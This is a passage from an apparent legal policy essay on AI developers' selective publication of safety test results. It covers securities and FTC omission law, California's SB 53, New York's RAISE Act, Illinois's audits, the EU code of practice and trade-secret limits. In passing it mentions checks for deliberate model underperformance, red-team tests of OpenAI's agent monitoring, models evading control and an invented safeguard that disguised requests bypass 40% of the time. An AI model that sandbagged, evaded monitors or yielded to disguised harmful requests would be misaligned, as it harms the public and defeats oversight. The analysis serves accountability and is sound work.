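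She also argues that developers should publish their safety practices in enough detail for competitors to copy them, which conflicts directly with Anthropic's aim of stopping competitors from learning how to work faster. Both aims are reasonable, and a developer could often satisfy both by separating the evidence about safeguards from the evidence about research methods. That separation is much harder for measures of how quickly AI improves AI, because the same figures are evidence about both the danger and the methods.

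### Tests that nobody reports

In all these cases a reviewer at least knew that some evidence was missing, but a developer can also run a test and never mention it.

The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers could test several private versions of a model there and withdraw scores they did not want. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

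Testing many versions and publishing only the highest score can inflate that score even if no version is better than the others. If the 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A reader who saw only that score could not correct it without knowing how many versions were tested.

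Chatbot Arena measures what people like, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose the chatbot's weapons safeguard from the invented lawsuit would pass any one round of testing only 20% of the time. If the developer runs ten independent rounds, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The developer could then truthfully publish a passing round without saying how many rounds it ran. The denominator was also missing in *Concord v. Anthropic*, but here no judge can order the developer to supply it.

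Results from unreleased models can also change the conclusions drawn from public ones. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had given METR these models' scores and let it use them, so in this case an outside review supplied evidence missing from the public record.

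Reviewers try to find other unreported results by asking about them. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming at any point in training, including in earlier versions. It also asked whether researchers would consider any other undisclosed information essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR could not publish the answers. These questions help only if the developer answers accurately, and Anthropic's first answer about training pressure shows that even a cooperative company can get one wrong.

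### The companies that admit reviewers

Most of this record, including both misleading selections, is about Anthropic. That doesn't show that Anthropic is the worst offender, because METR has not reviewed all developers equally. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, its *Updates* page lists seven reviews, tests or exercises devoted to Anthropic alone, three devoted to OpenAI, and none devoted to Google or Meta, which appear in METR's record mainly through the four-company pilot. xAI, which makes the Grok models, appears only in a list of companies that have published safety policies. METR has documented no gap between xAI's public and private evidence, but nothing in its list indicates that it has ever seen the private evidence.

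OpenAI has let reviewers closely examine one part of its safety work, the monitoring of its internal AI agents. In October 2026, METR reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested this monitoring and found several problems. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. These exercises produced new evidence, but we can't judge from them whether either company had published a fair selection of what it already knew.

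Ranking developers by their documented gaps would therefore penalize those that allow scrutiny. The court cases on selective waiver have the same bias.

A company that grants access can also be selective about what it shares. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected for the November study, but could refuse individual requests. METR depends on good relations with the companies it reviews, and has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. For both reasons, the published record probably understates how often private evidence is worse than public evidence, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

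## Which laws already penalise misleading safety claims and control redactions?

American securities and consumer law can punish a company for a true statement that misleads people because of what it omits. Since January 2026, California has also banned misleading claims about catastrophic AI risk and required developers to explain some of their redactions. New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. A developer that breaks these laws usually faces a fine or damages, but the material it withheld may stay private, whereas waiver gives that material to the other side.

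Suppose the chatbot's developer truthfully reports that its weapons safeguard stopped all 100 requests in a test. The testers had asked for help directly. When they disguised their requests in a second test, the chatbot gave dangerous answers to 40 out of 100. The developer does not mention the second test.

### From silence to half-truth

The SEC's Rule 10b-5(b) bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also bans omitting a material fact if the omission makes what the company did say misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

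The leading decision on omissions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for high-sulfur fuel oil was shrinking, and its shares fell about 41%.

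Moab, an investor, sued Macquarie. SEC rules required the company to disclose known trends likely to affect its revenue, and Moab argued that breaking this duty was enough to violate Rule 10b-5(b). The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the rule covers half-truths but not "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing and its silence has no particular meaning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake: not mentioning it to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

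In another of the Court's examples, which is closer to safety testing, a landowner tells a buyer about two roads that might be built near the property but not about a third that might cut through it.

Silence alone does not violate the rule, because the rule only requires a company to complete the "statements made", so an investor must first identify a statement. Congress was stricter about registration statements, the documents companies file before offering securities to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company can be liable for leaving out a fact the law required, even if nothing else in the document is misleading. The SEC can also enforce its own disclosure rules when investors cannot sue.

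For a half-truth claim over the invented test result, an investor would have to establish four things:

1. The developer made a statement, here that the safeguard stopped all 100 requests.
2. It left out a fact, here the 40 failures.
3. Without that fact, the statement gave a misleading impression.
4. The omitted fact was material.

The third step is the hardest. If the developer wrote that the result shows "our safeguard works", the failures plainly matter. If it wrote that the safeguard stopped 100 direct requests and that the test did not cover disguised ones, a reader has less reason to assume the safeguard would stop those too. The Court in *Macquarie* expressly declined to decide when a statement becomes a half-truth, so the decision does not settle how much such a caveat would help.

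Investors who sue must also prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss. The business customer who bought the chatbot would have to sue under a different law.

### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The FTC presumes that safety claims meet the second condition. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

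The FTC also distinguishes half-truths from silence, but a company that stays silent about a danger can still break the law. In a 1984 case, International Harvester had sold tractors whose hot fuel could shoot out when the driver opened the tank. The Commission decided that the company's failure to warn drivers adequately was not deceptive, because it was a pure omission. But it found the failure unfair, because the injuries were severe, drivers could not reasonably avoid a danger they did not know about, and a warning would have cost little.

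If the chatbot's developer advertised its 100 refusals as proof that the safeguard worked, the FTC would have a good argument that the advertisement was deceptive. If the developer published nothing about the safeguard, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness and show that the silence was likely to cause substantial harm. The FTC can demand the test records during an investigation. The customer cannot sue under the FTC Act but may have a claim under state law.

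### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, addresses catastrophic risks from AI. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A claim about a bioweapons safeguard concerns such a risk, but most claims about accuracy, bias or copyright do not.

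SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements by a developer about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the ban does not cover claims about a dangerous model trained with less. The ban extends beyond official reports, so a misleading statement in a blog post or interview could violate it. SB 53 also forbids large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

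The ban does not mention omissions, but the word "misleading" would add little if it did not cover half-truths, since the ban on false statements already covers lies. A court would therefore probably treat the hypothetical developer's claim as misleading if a reader would take the 100 refusals as representative of how the safeguard performs.

The developer could still escape liability if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If its engineers had found that the second test used an outdated version of the safeguard, leaving that test out might be honest and reasonable. If they had never looked at the results, the developer might have been honest but would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators added this exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million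 in the same round of changes. The enacted maximum is $1 million per violation.

The exception would probably help in closer cases. For example, Anthropic stated in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, which matched the company's central estimate. The exception might protect that statement if it counted as one about managing catastrophic risk.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and of their results. It can do this in a system card. If the second test was part of such an assessment, omitting it might violate this duty even if the claim about the first test was not misleading. But the law requires summaries of assessments rather than a list of tests, so a developer could argue that one sentence about the safeguard's overall performance was enough.

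**Redactions.** A developer may redact the documents SB 53 requires it to publish, but only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

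The law firm ZwillGen has warned developers that excessive redaction could undercut their disclosures, but the statutory text leaves them some discretion. A note that reads "results of further tests removed to protect public safety" roughly describes what is missing and why without revealing that the chatbot failed. A regulator could argue that "character" includes whether the results were unfavourable. It could also argue that public safety may justify removing the disguised prompts, but not the count of 40 failures.

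These rules apply only to information that a developer removes from a document. If the developer never puts the second test into the system card, it has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to give a reason or keep the results for five years. It would have to do both if it had included the test and then redacted it.

SB 53 gives no one outside the company a routine right to read the unredacted documents. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, normally every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from public-records requests. Employees who work on critical safety risks may also report a suspected violation to the state attorney general, and the developer may not forbid or punish such reports.

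Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. They apply only to large developers, even though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller frontier developers too.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 into an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice announced in late September that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). An investigator with subpoena power can ask for redacted passages and for tests that a developer never mentioned, although the developer can still assert privilege.

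Bonta sued OpenAI three weeks ago, on November 15. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people.

The suit may reveal little about SB 53 in particular. California also has general laws against false advertising and unfair business practices, and SB 53 doesn't remove developers' duties under other laws. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the narrower approach a mistake.

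The gap is partly explained by the definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within 15 days. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A hack that injures nobody and causes limited damage could easily fall outside the definition. The ban on misleading statements doesn't require an incident, so a developer could break it by misdescribing safeguards that had never failed.

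### New York's weaker second draft

The first version of New York's law would have given officials much more access. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), the attorney general could have asked to see a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer would also have had to keep records of its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

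The governor negotiated a replacement and signed it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies California's rules on misleading statements and redactions almost word for word. It also lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

The replacement was also stronger in some respects. The first version explicitly banned misleading "omissions", but only if the developer made them knowingly, and only in or regarding the documents the act required. The new ban covers any statement about catastrophic risk and does not require the state to prove knowledge, although the developer can invoke the same good-faith exception as in California.

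New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives nobody outside the company a standing right to read unredacted safety documents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The office may also consider further reporting requirements, including making developers send it their frameworks, so officials could regain some access through regulations.

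New York's rules would affect the hypothetical developer much as California's would. The first version of New York's law would have required it to keep detailed records of the second test if that test was part of an assessment under its safety plan, and the attorney general could have demanded those records in an investigation. The replacement only requires developers to keep what they have redacted.

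### Illinois sends in an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 uses nearly the same language on misleading statements and redactions. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, which begin in 2028.

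The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted version of everything the developer published under the act, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

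This resembles *in camera* review, in which a judge privately reads the documents that one side wants to withhold. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the bans on misleading statements and unnecessary redactions. In the invented case, an auditor who asked for all the safeguard's tests could find the 40 failures and report that the published claim was misleading. But the act does not require the auditor to ask for every test, and a developer might argue that an unmentioned test was not "reasonably necessary" to the audit.

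An auditor cannot order the developer to publish anything, as a judge could order it to hand over a document. The auditor reports any material deviations from the law, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted copy, and the developer may still make the permitted redactions if they ask for access to the report. The act also exempts any unredacted audit report held by either agency from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one in some cases.

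The maximum penalties match New York's. In both states only the attorney general can seek them, and customers have no right to sue under the act.

### The European regulator reads the full report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and they may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

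Developers that sign the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agree to give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. The model report must be unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions, and must include the results of the developer's risk analysis. It must also include random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which prevent the developer from choosing only its best transcripts if it draws them honestly. The public may get a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

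If the invented developer had signed the code, it should have reported the second test to the AI Office. It could still publish only the 100 refusals, since the code mainly covers disclosure to the regulator. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information and access to models. Under the AI Act, it can fine a developer that answers such a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This makes a test harder to hide from the regulator than from the public.

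| Law | Who can read the unredacted safety documents | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody routinely; the attorney general through an investigation or lawsuit | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nobody routinely; the attorney general through an investigation or lawsuit | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
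| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office, if the developer signed the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### A fine leaves the file closed

If a developer cites its 100 refusals in court as proof that the safeguard works, subject-matter waiver may require it to give the customer its privileged records of the second test, but does not impose a fine.

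If the developer makes the same claim on its website, California can fine it up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the penalty. The money goes to the state, and SB 53 does not require the developer to publish the second test afterwards. Readers may learn of the failures from the attorney general's court filings, but a judge can seal filings that contain trade secrets.

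The redaction rules are also limited because they do not automatically make a developer restore a passage it redacted without giving a true reason. If the developer gives no reason, the state can penalise it for publishing a document that does not comply. If it gives a false reason, it may also have made a misleading statement. Some developers voluntarily let outside reviewers check their redactions, but California and New York do not require this.

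The FTC can sometimes make a company correct a false impression. In the 1970s it ordered the maker of Listerine, a mouthwash, to state in its advertising that the product would not help prevent colds, and an appeals court largely upheld the order. A similar order could require the chatbot's developer to tell customers that disguised requests often got past its safeguard. Customers would learn this without seeing the prompts or the rest of the file, but only after the FTC had investigated and won.

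A lawsuit over a misleading statement can also lead to waiver. If California sued the developer under SB 53, it could demand the ordinary test records, which were never privileged. The developer might reply that it had acted in good faith because its lawyers had approved the wording. California privilege law would apply, but that defence would probably waive privilege over the lawyers' advice, as in Bilzerian's case.

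## Does the reasoning behind waiver carry over to trade secrets and hazardous information?

The reasoning carries over to trade secrets better than to hazardous information. If a developer advertises one good safety result, a legislature could fairly require it to report the results of related tests, even if the developer considers them trade secrets. Existing trade secret law would not impose this reporting requirement, because an owner who publishes one secret keeps its rights in the others. The legislature should not make the developer publish material that could help somebody build a weapon, because the people this would endanger have done nothing unfair.

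Nobody appears to have proposed subject-matter waiver for AI developers' published safety claims. The closest proposal, in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), is a three-part test for judges deciding how much access a litigant should get to an AI system. The test draws on relevance, proportionality and necessity, and uses the litigant's legal claim as a baseline.

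An argument from waiver law to AI developers needs four premises:

1. The developer gains something from the evidence it publishes.
2. The evidence it withholds concerns the same subject, and the partial picture misleads.
3. The law may make protection for the withheld evidence depend on fair use of it.
4. Completing the picture is a proportionate cure.

The invented developer, which reported its 100 refusals and left out the second test with its 40 failures, makes a useful test case.

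### What the developer gains and what readers miss

A litigant shows a judge a helpful document in order to win, but developers have more mixed reasons for publishing safety results. If the hypothetical developer puts its 100 refusals in a sales brochure, it hopes to sell more chatbots. But California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a company that publishes a summary because the law requires it has not chosen to use it as a sword.

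Still, a company can benefit from a compulsory report by quoting the most favorable part to persuade somebody, such as a customer deciding whether to buy or an official deciding whether to investigate. A developer that publishes an embarrassing result gains no such advantage, and courts have refused to extend a waiver when the disclosed statement hurt the party that disclosed it.

It is harder to establish whether the partial picture misleads, because someone has to know what is missing. Cen and colleagues describe this problem in two criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. The defendants wanted to examine its source code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused, partly because it thought published studies and expert testimony were enough to assess the program. In *State v. Pickett*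 (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it and had a financial interest in the result.

The New Jersey court had also heard about FST, a similar program. An audit of FST's code had found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which nobody could have learned from the published description of the method. FST later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

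*Pickett* comes close to a sword-and-shield rule for trade secrets. The prosecution relied on the developer's published tests while resisting scrutiny of the code behind them, and the court would not allow it to do both. But the court ordered access to the code because the defendant needed to challenge the evidence against him, and it did not hold that the developer had waived anything by publishing. The decision is also unusual. Cen and colleagues surveyed 24 disputes over TrueAllele's code and found that judges declined to order disclosure in 21.

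Developers can fairly object that every summary leaves something out, so a loose test for misleading omissions would count every summary as misleading. The omission in the hypothetical example is clearly misleading, though, because the safeguard failed 40% of the time when users disguised their requests.

### Who takes the opponent's place?

The sword-and-shield rule protects a litigant who could lose a case because of evidence they cannot test. Readers of a safety report don't face that risk, and the appeals court let von Bulow keep his undisclosed conversations with his lawyer privileged for much the same reason.

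Customers have the most obvious stake. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of a California disclosure law, mentions parents choosing chatbots for their children, financial advisers with duties to clients, and purchasing managers in regulated industries. A large corporate customer can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the related tests, but an individual subscriber can't. A person injured by a weapon may never have been a customer.

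Regulators can do more for these people. They can demand records, and some courts accept that the state has an interest in fairness outside the courtroom. The leading recent example is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld Oregon's requirement that drug manufacturers explain large price increases and report their costs, revenue and profits on the drugs concerned. The court rejected a free-speech challenge, reasoning that manufacturers know far more than buyers do and that the state may narrow the gap to preserve a "fair bargaining process". Oregon was itself a major buyer, spending more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on drugs for people in two of its public health programs.

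*Stolfi* supports the idea that a market can need protection from one-sided information. But Oregon's law applies to any manufacturer whose prices rise enough, whether or not it has boasted about them, so it is a precedent for a general duty to disclose and only indirectly for a penalty for selective disclosure. Someone who wants the invented developer's second test published could reasonably ask why the duty to publish it should depend on what the developer said about the first.

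One argument against a general duty is that it would burden developers that made no claims. A rule triggered by publication would apply only to developers that had tried to influence people, so it would not cover one that kept quiet, however dangerous its model was.

A customer who sues is an opponent in the full sense and can use ordinary discovery and existing waiver law, so the analogy to waiver is needed only before a lawsuit. At that stage, a regulator that could read the whole file would be a reasonable substitute for an opponent. Giving the same right to any curious reader would be much harder to justify, since most readers have lost nothing and some work for competitors.

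### What publication does to a trade secret

Publishing a trade secret destroys it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court said that owners who reveal a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential lose their property right in it.

A federal court recently applied this rule to ChatGPT. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* describes *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, in which a woman without a lawyer accused the company of taking AI frameworks she had developed in conversations with its chatbot. The court dismissed her trade secret claim because she had shared the frameworks with OpenAI without taking any reasonable steps to keep them secret. She lost protection for what she had typed, but the court's reasoning would not have affected a related idea she had kept secret.

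The same limit helps explain why the two training datasets in *Concord v. Anthropic* stayed restricted to the opposing lawyers. The music publishers had argued against the restriction by citing other AI companies' disclosures about their own products and a 2021 article that predated Claude. Van Keulen rejected the argument because Anthropic said it had never publicly disclosed using either dataset. If it had, she wrote, confidentiality would not have been appropriate.

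By publishing its 100 refusals, the hypothetical developer gives up any claim that this figure is secret, but it gives up no claim over the results of the second test. A court might still doubt that the 40 failures were ever a trade secret. A rival might save time by learning which disguises worked, but would gain less from the failure rate alone. The developer could not establish a trade secret just by arguing that the figure would put customers off.

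Trade secret law has no equivalent of subject-matter waiver because it deals with a different wrong. If a rival stole the results of the second test, the fact that the developer had misled its customers about the first would be a poor defence.

This also shows why ending trade secret protection altogether would be excessive. When a litigant waives privilege, the opponent it treated unfairly gets the documents. If a developer lost its trade secrets for misleading customers, every competitor could use them, though none had been misled. Requiring the developer to tell customers about the 40 failures would correct the unfairness without giving its testing methods to the industry.

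### A property right with conditions

Any such requirement would have to comply with the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *Monsanto* held that trade secrets can count as property under this clause, but it also gave governments considerable freedom to attach conditions.

Monsanto, a chemical company, spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. It had to submit this kind of data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a pesticide for sale. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose much of that data to the public, and Monsanto sued.

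The Court divided the data by when Monsanto had submitted it. Before October 1972 the pesticide law contained no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably have expected the agency to keep the data secret forever. Between then and September 1978 the law expressly protected data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data could be a taking for which the government might have to pay. From October 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose the data, and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell its products. The Court said that such an exchange could "hardly be called a taking", provided that the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

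The Supreme Court also quoted *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), which held that a manufacturer's right to keep its processes secret was subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product "in promotion of fair dealing". This holding is the closest these cases come to the third premise, because it lets the state limit secrecy to stop a seller from misleading buyers.

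The 1978 law is also a helpful model because it distinguished evidence that a product was safe from knowledge of how to make it. It opened safety data but generally kept manufacturing processes and some details of ingredients secret, unless disclosure was necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It also barred the EPA from giving the safety data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. For AI, a failure rate would usually count as safety evidence and training methods as knowledge of how to make the product, though measurements of how fast AI improves AI are both.

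An AI developer that publishes a blog post differs from Monsanto because it receives nothing from the state, whereas Monsanto received a government licence. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that the government could not take part of farmers' raisin crops in return for letting them sell the rest, since selling raisins was not a special government benefit. But the Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about disclosing the hazards of dangerous products. A model that might help people make biological weapons is more like a pesticide than a food in this respect.

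Companies have won some of these cases. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. The law could destroy the value of the companies' secret recipes without compensation, and the state's strong interest in public health was not enough to uphold it.

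The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Stolfi*. Oregon's agency normally publishes what manufacturers report, but it may publish a trade secret only if the public interest requires it. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, argued that every use of that exception would be a taking. The court rejected the claim because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a similar public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably have expected absolute secrecy. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed that the takings claim failed.

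Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* explains that PhRMA lost largely because it had attacked the exception in all its possible uses. A manufacturer that objected to the disclosure of one particular secret might do better. PhRMA (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, overstated it by saying that drug manufacturers can never bring takings claims over their secrets.

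For AI developers, timing could matter as much as the strength of the public interest. SB 53 now expressly allows them to redact trade secrets from the documents it requires. A developer that withheld results under that permission could compare itself to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. A new rule would be much safer if it covered only claims made after it took effect.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

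A pending case may show how much room states have to require disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. It makes no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a limited summary the next day.

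In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) separates xAI's two property claims. The more ambitious is that California is taking the secrets outright, as if it had built a road across xAI's land. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over trade secrets. The other is that California's law damages the secrets' value so badly and unexpectedly that the state must pay. Courts judge that claim by the economic harm, the public purpose and what the owner could reasonably have expected.

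PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4 to suspend California's law. He accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

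The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and states can regulate commercial speech more easily than political speech. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

On November 18, 2026, the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal, which is only about whether to suspend California's law while the case continues. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

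A victory for California would not settle whether a state could require the invented developer to disclose its second test. The state's lawyers argue that AB 2013 requires only general information and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. If a rule required specific test results, developers could identify specific secrets. Hattingh considers SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act safer than AB 2013 because they address threats to many lives and exempt trade secrets. A waiver-style rule for safety evidence would also address such threats, but by design it would not exempt trade secrets.

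The property claims could also become stronger if the Supreme Court changes its approach. Kapczynski, a legal scholar, warns that language in a recent takings case treats almost any limit on an owner's right to exclude others as an automatic taking, which would threaten much ordinary regulation. The Court said in *Monsanto* that this right is central to a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit declined to treat Oregon's law as an automatic taking, but other courts might decide differently.

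The best free-speech precedent for requiring a speaker to add facts to a partial disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might have to pay other costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to mention those costs. By the same reasoning, a state could probably make the hypothetical developer add its 40 failures to an advertisement about its 100 refusals. Making the developer publish hundreds of transcripts, or its opinions about the future of AI, would be harder to justify. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they defined categories such as hate speech, because it saw those explanations as more than product information.

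### How courts let opponents read trade secrets

Courts rarely need to destroy a trade secret's secrecy to be fair to the other side in a lawsuit. They require the owner to produce it under a protective order, which limits who may read it and how they may use it.

The restrictions on Anthropic's records in *Concord* came from an order of this kind. Van Keulen warned that a confidentiality label under the order does not by itself keep a document out of the public record. If Anthropic wants the court to seal a record it files, it has to separately justify keeping that record secret.

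Protective orders weaken the analogy with waiver. A valid privilege keeps the opponent from seeing a document at all, so courts needed a way to stop litigants from abusing the privilege. They had less need for one with trade secrets, because the opponent could usually read them under a protective order.

The public has no such access. A protective order works because the readers are few and the court knows who they are and can punish anyone who leaks. Nobody could enforce one against everyone who reads a system card. Outside court, the closest equivalent is confidential access for a regulator or an auditor, who could then say whether the published result was representative. Hattingh notes that disclosure to regulators might also meet some of the public interest in training data. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a litigant who cannot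 inspect a model's internal workings may learn as much by querying it many times and reading its logs.

Confidential access requires readers to trust the person who has seen the file. They would learn from that person that the 100 refusals gave too favorable an impression, but perhaps not by how much. In the invented case, the developer could publish the number of failures with little harm, so there would be no good reason to offer only a regulator's assurance.

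### When secrecy protects other people

The argument for waiver is weakest for hazardous information, because the penalty would fall on people who did nothing unfair. A company that waives its attorney-client privilege loses its own protection. If the invented developer had to publish the disguised prompts and the chatbot's answers because it had boasted about the first test, it would suffer some embarrassment, but everyone else would face a higher risk of attack.

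Courts already consider people outside a dispute when they order disclosure. Anthropic's users had done nothing to the music publishers, and their conversations with Claude might contain private details. Van Keulen did not let Anthropic withhold the conversations on privacy grounds, so the publishers got their evidence. To protect most of the users' privacy, she let Anthropic mark all the conversations confidential, because removing private details from millions of records would have been impractical.

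That solution works less well for instructions that could kill people, since even one leak might be catastrophic. It is safer to publish the result of a test without its contents. An attacker who reads that 40 of 100 disguised requests succeeded does not learn which disguise to use. The figure does draw attention to disguises as worth trying, which is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, but people who attack chatbots have known that for years. The risk grows as the description becomes more specific. A developer might reasonably publish the failure rate and keep the type of disguise confidential until it had fixed the problem.

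Freedom-of-information law offers a closer comparison than privilege, because government secrecy is also meant to protect other people. Under the official-acknowledgment rule, an agency that has disclosed classified information can't withhold it from people who request it. The D.C. Circuit set the usual test in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990). The requested information must be as specific as what the government has released, must match it, and must already be public through an official and documented disclosure.

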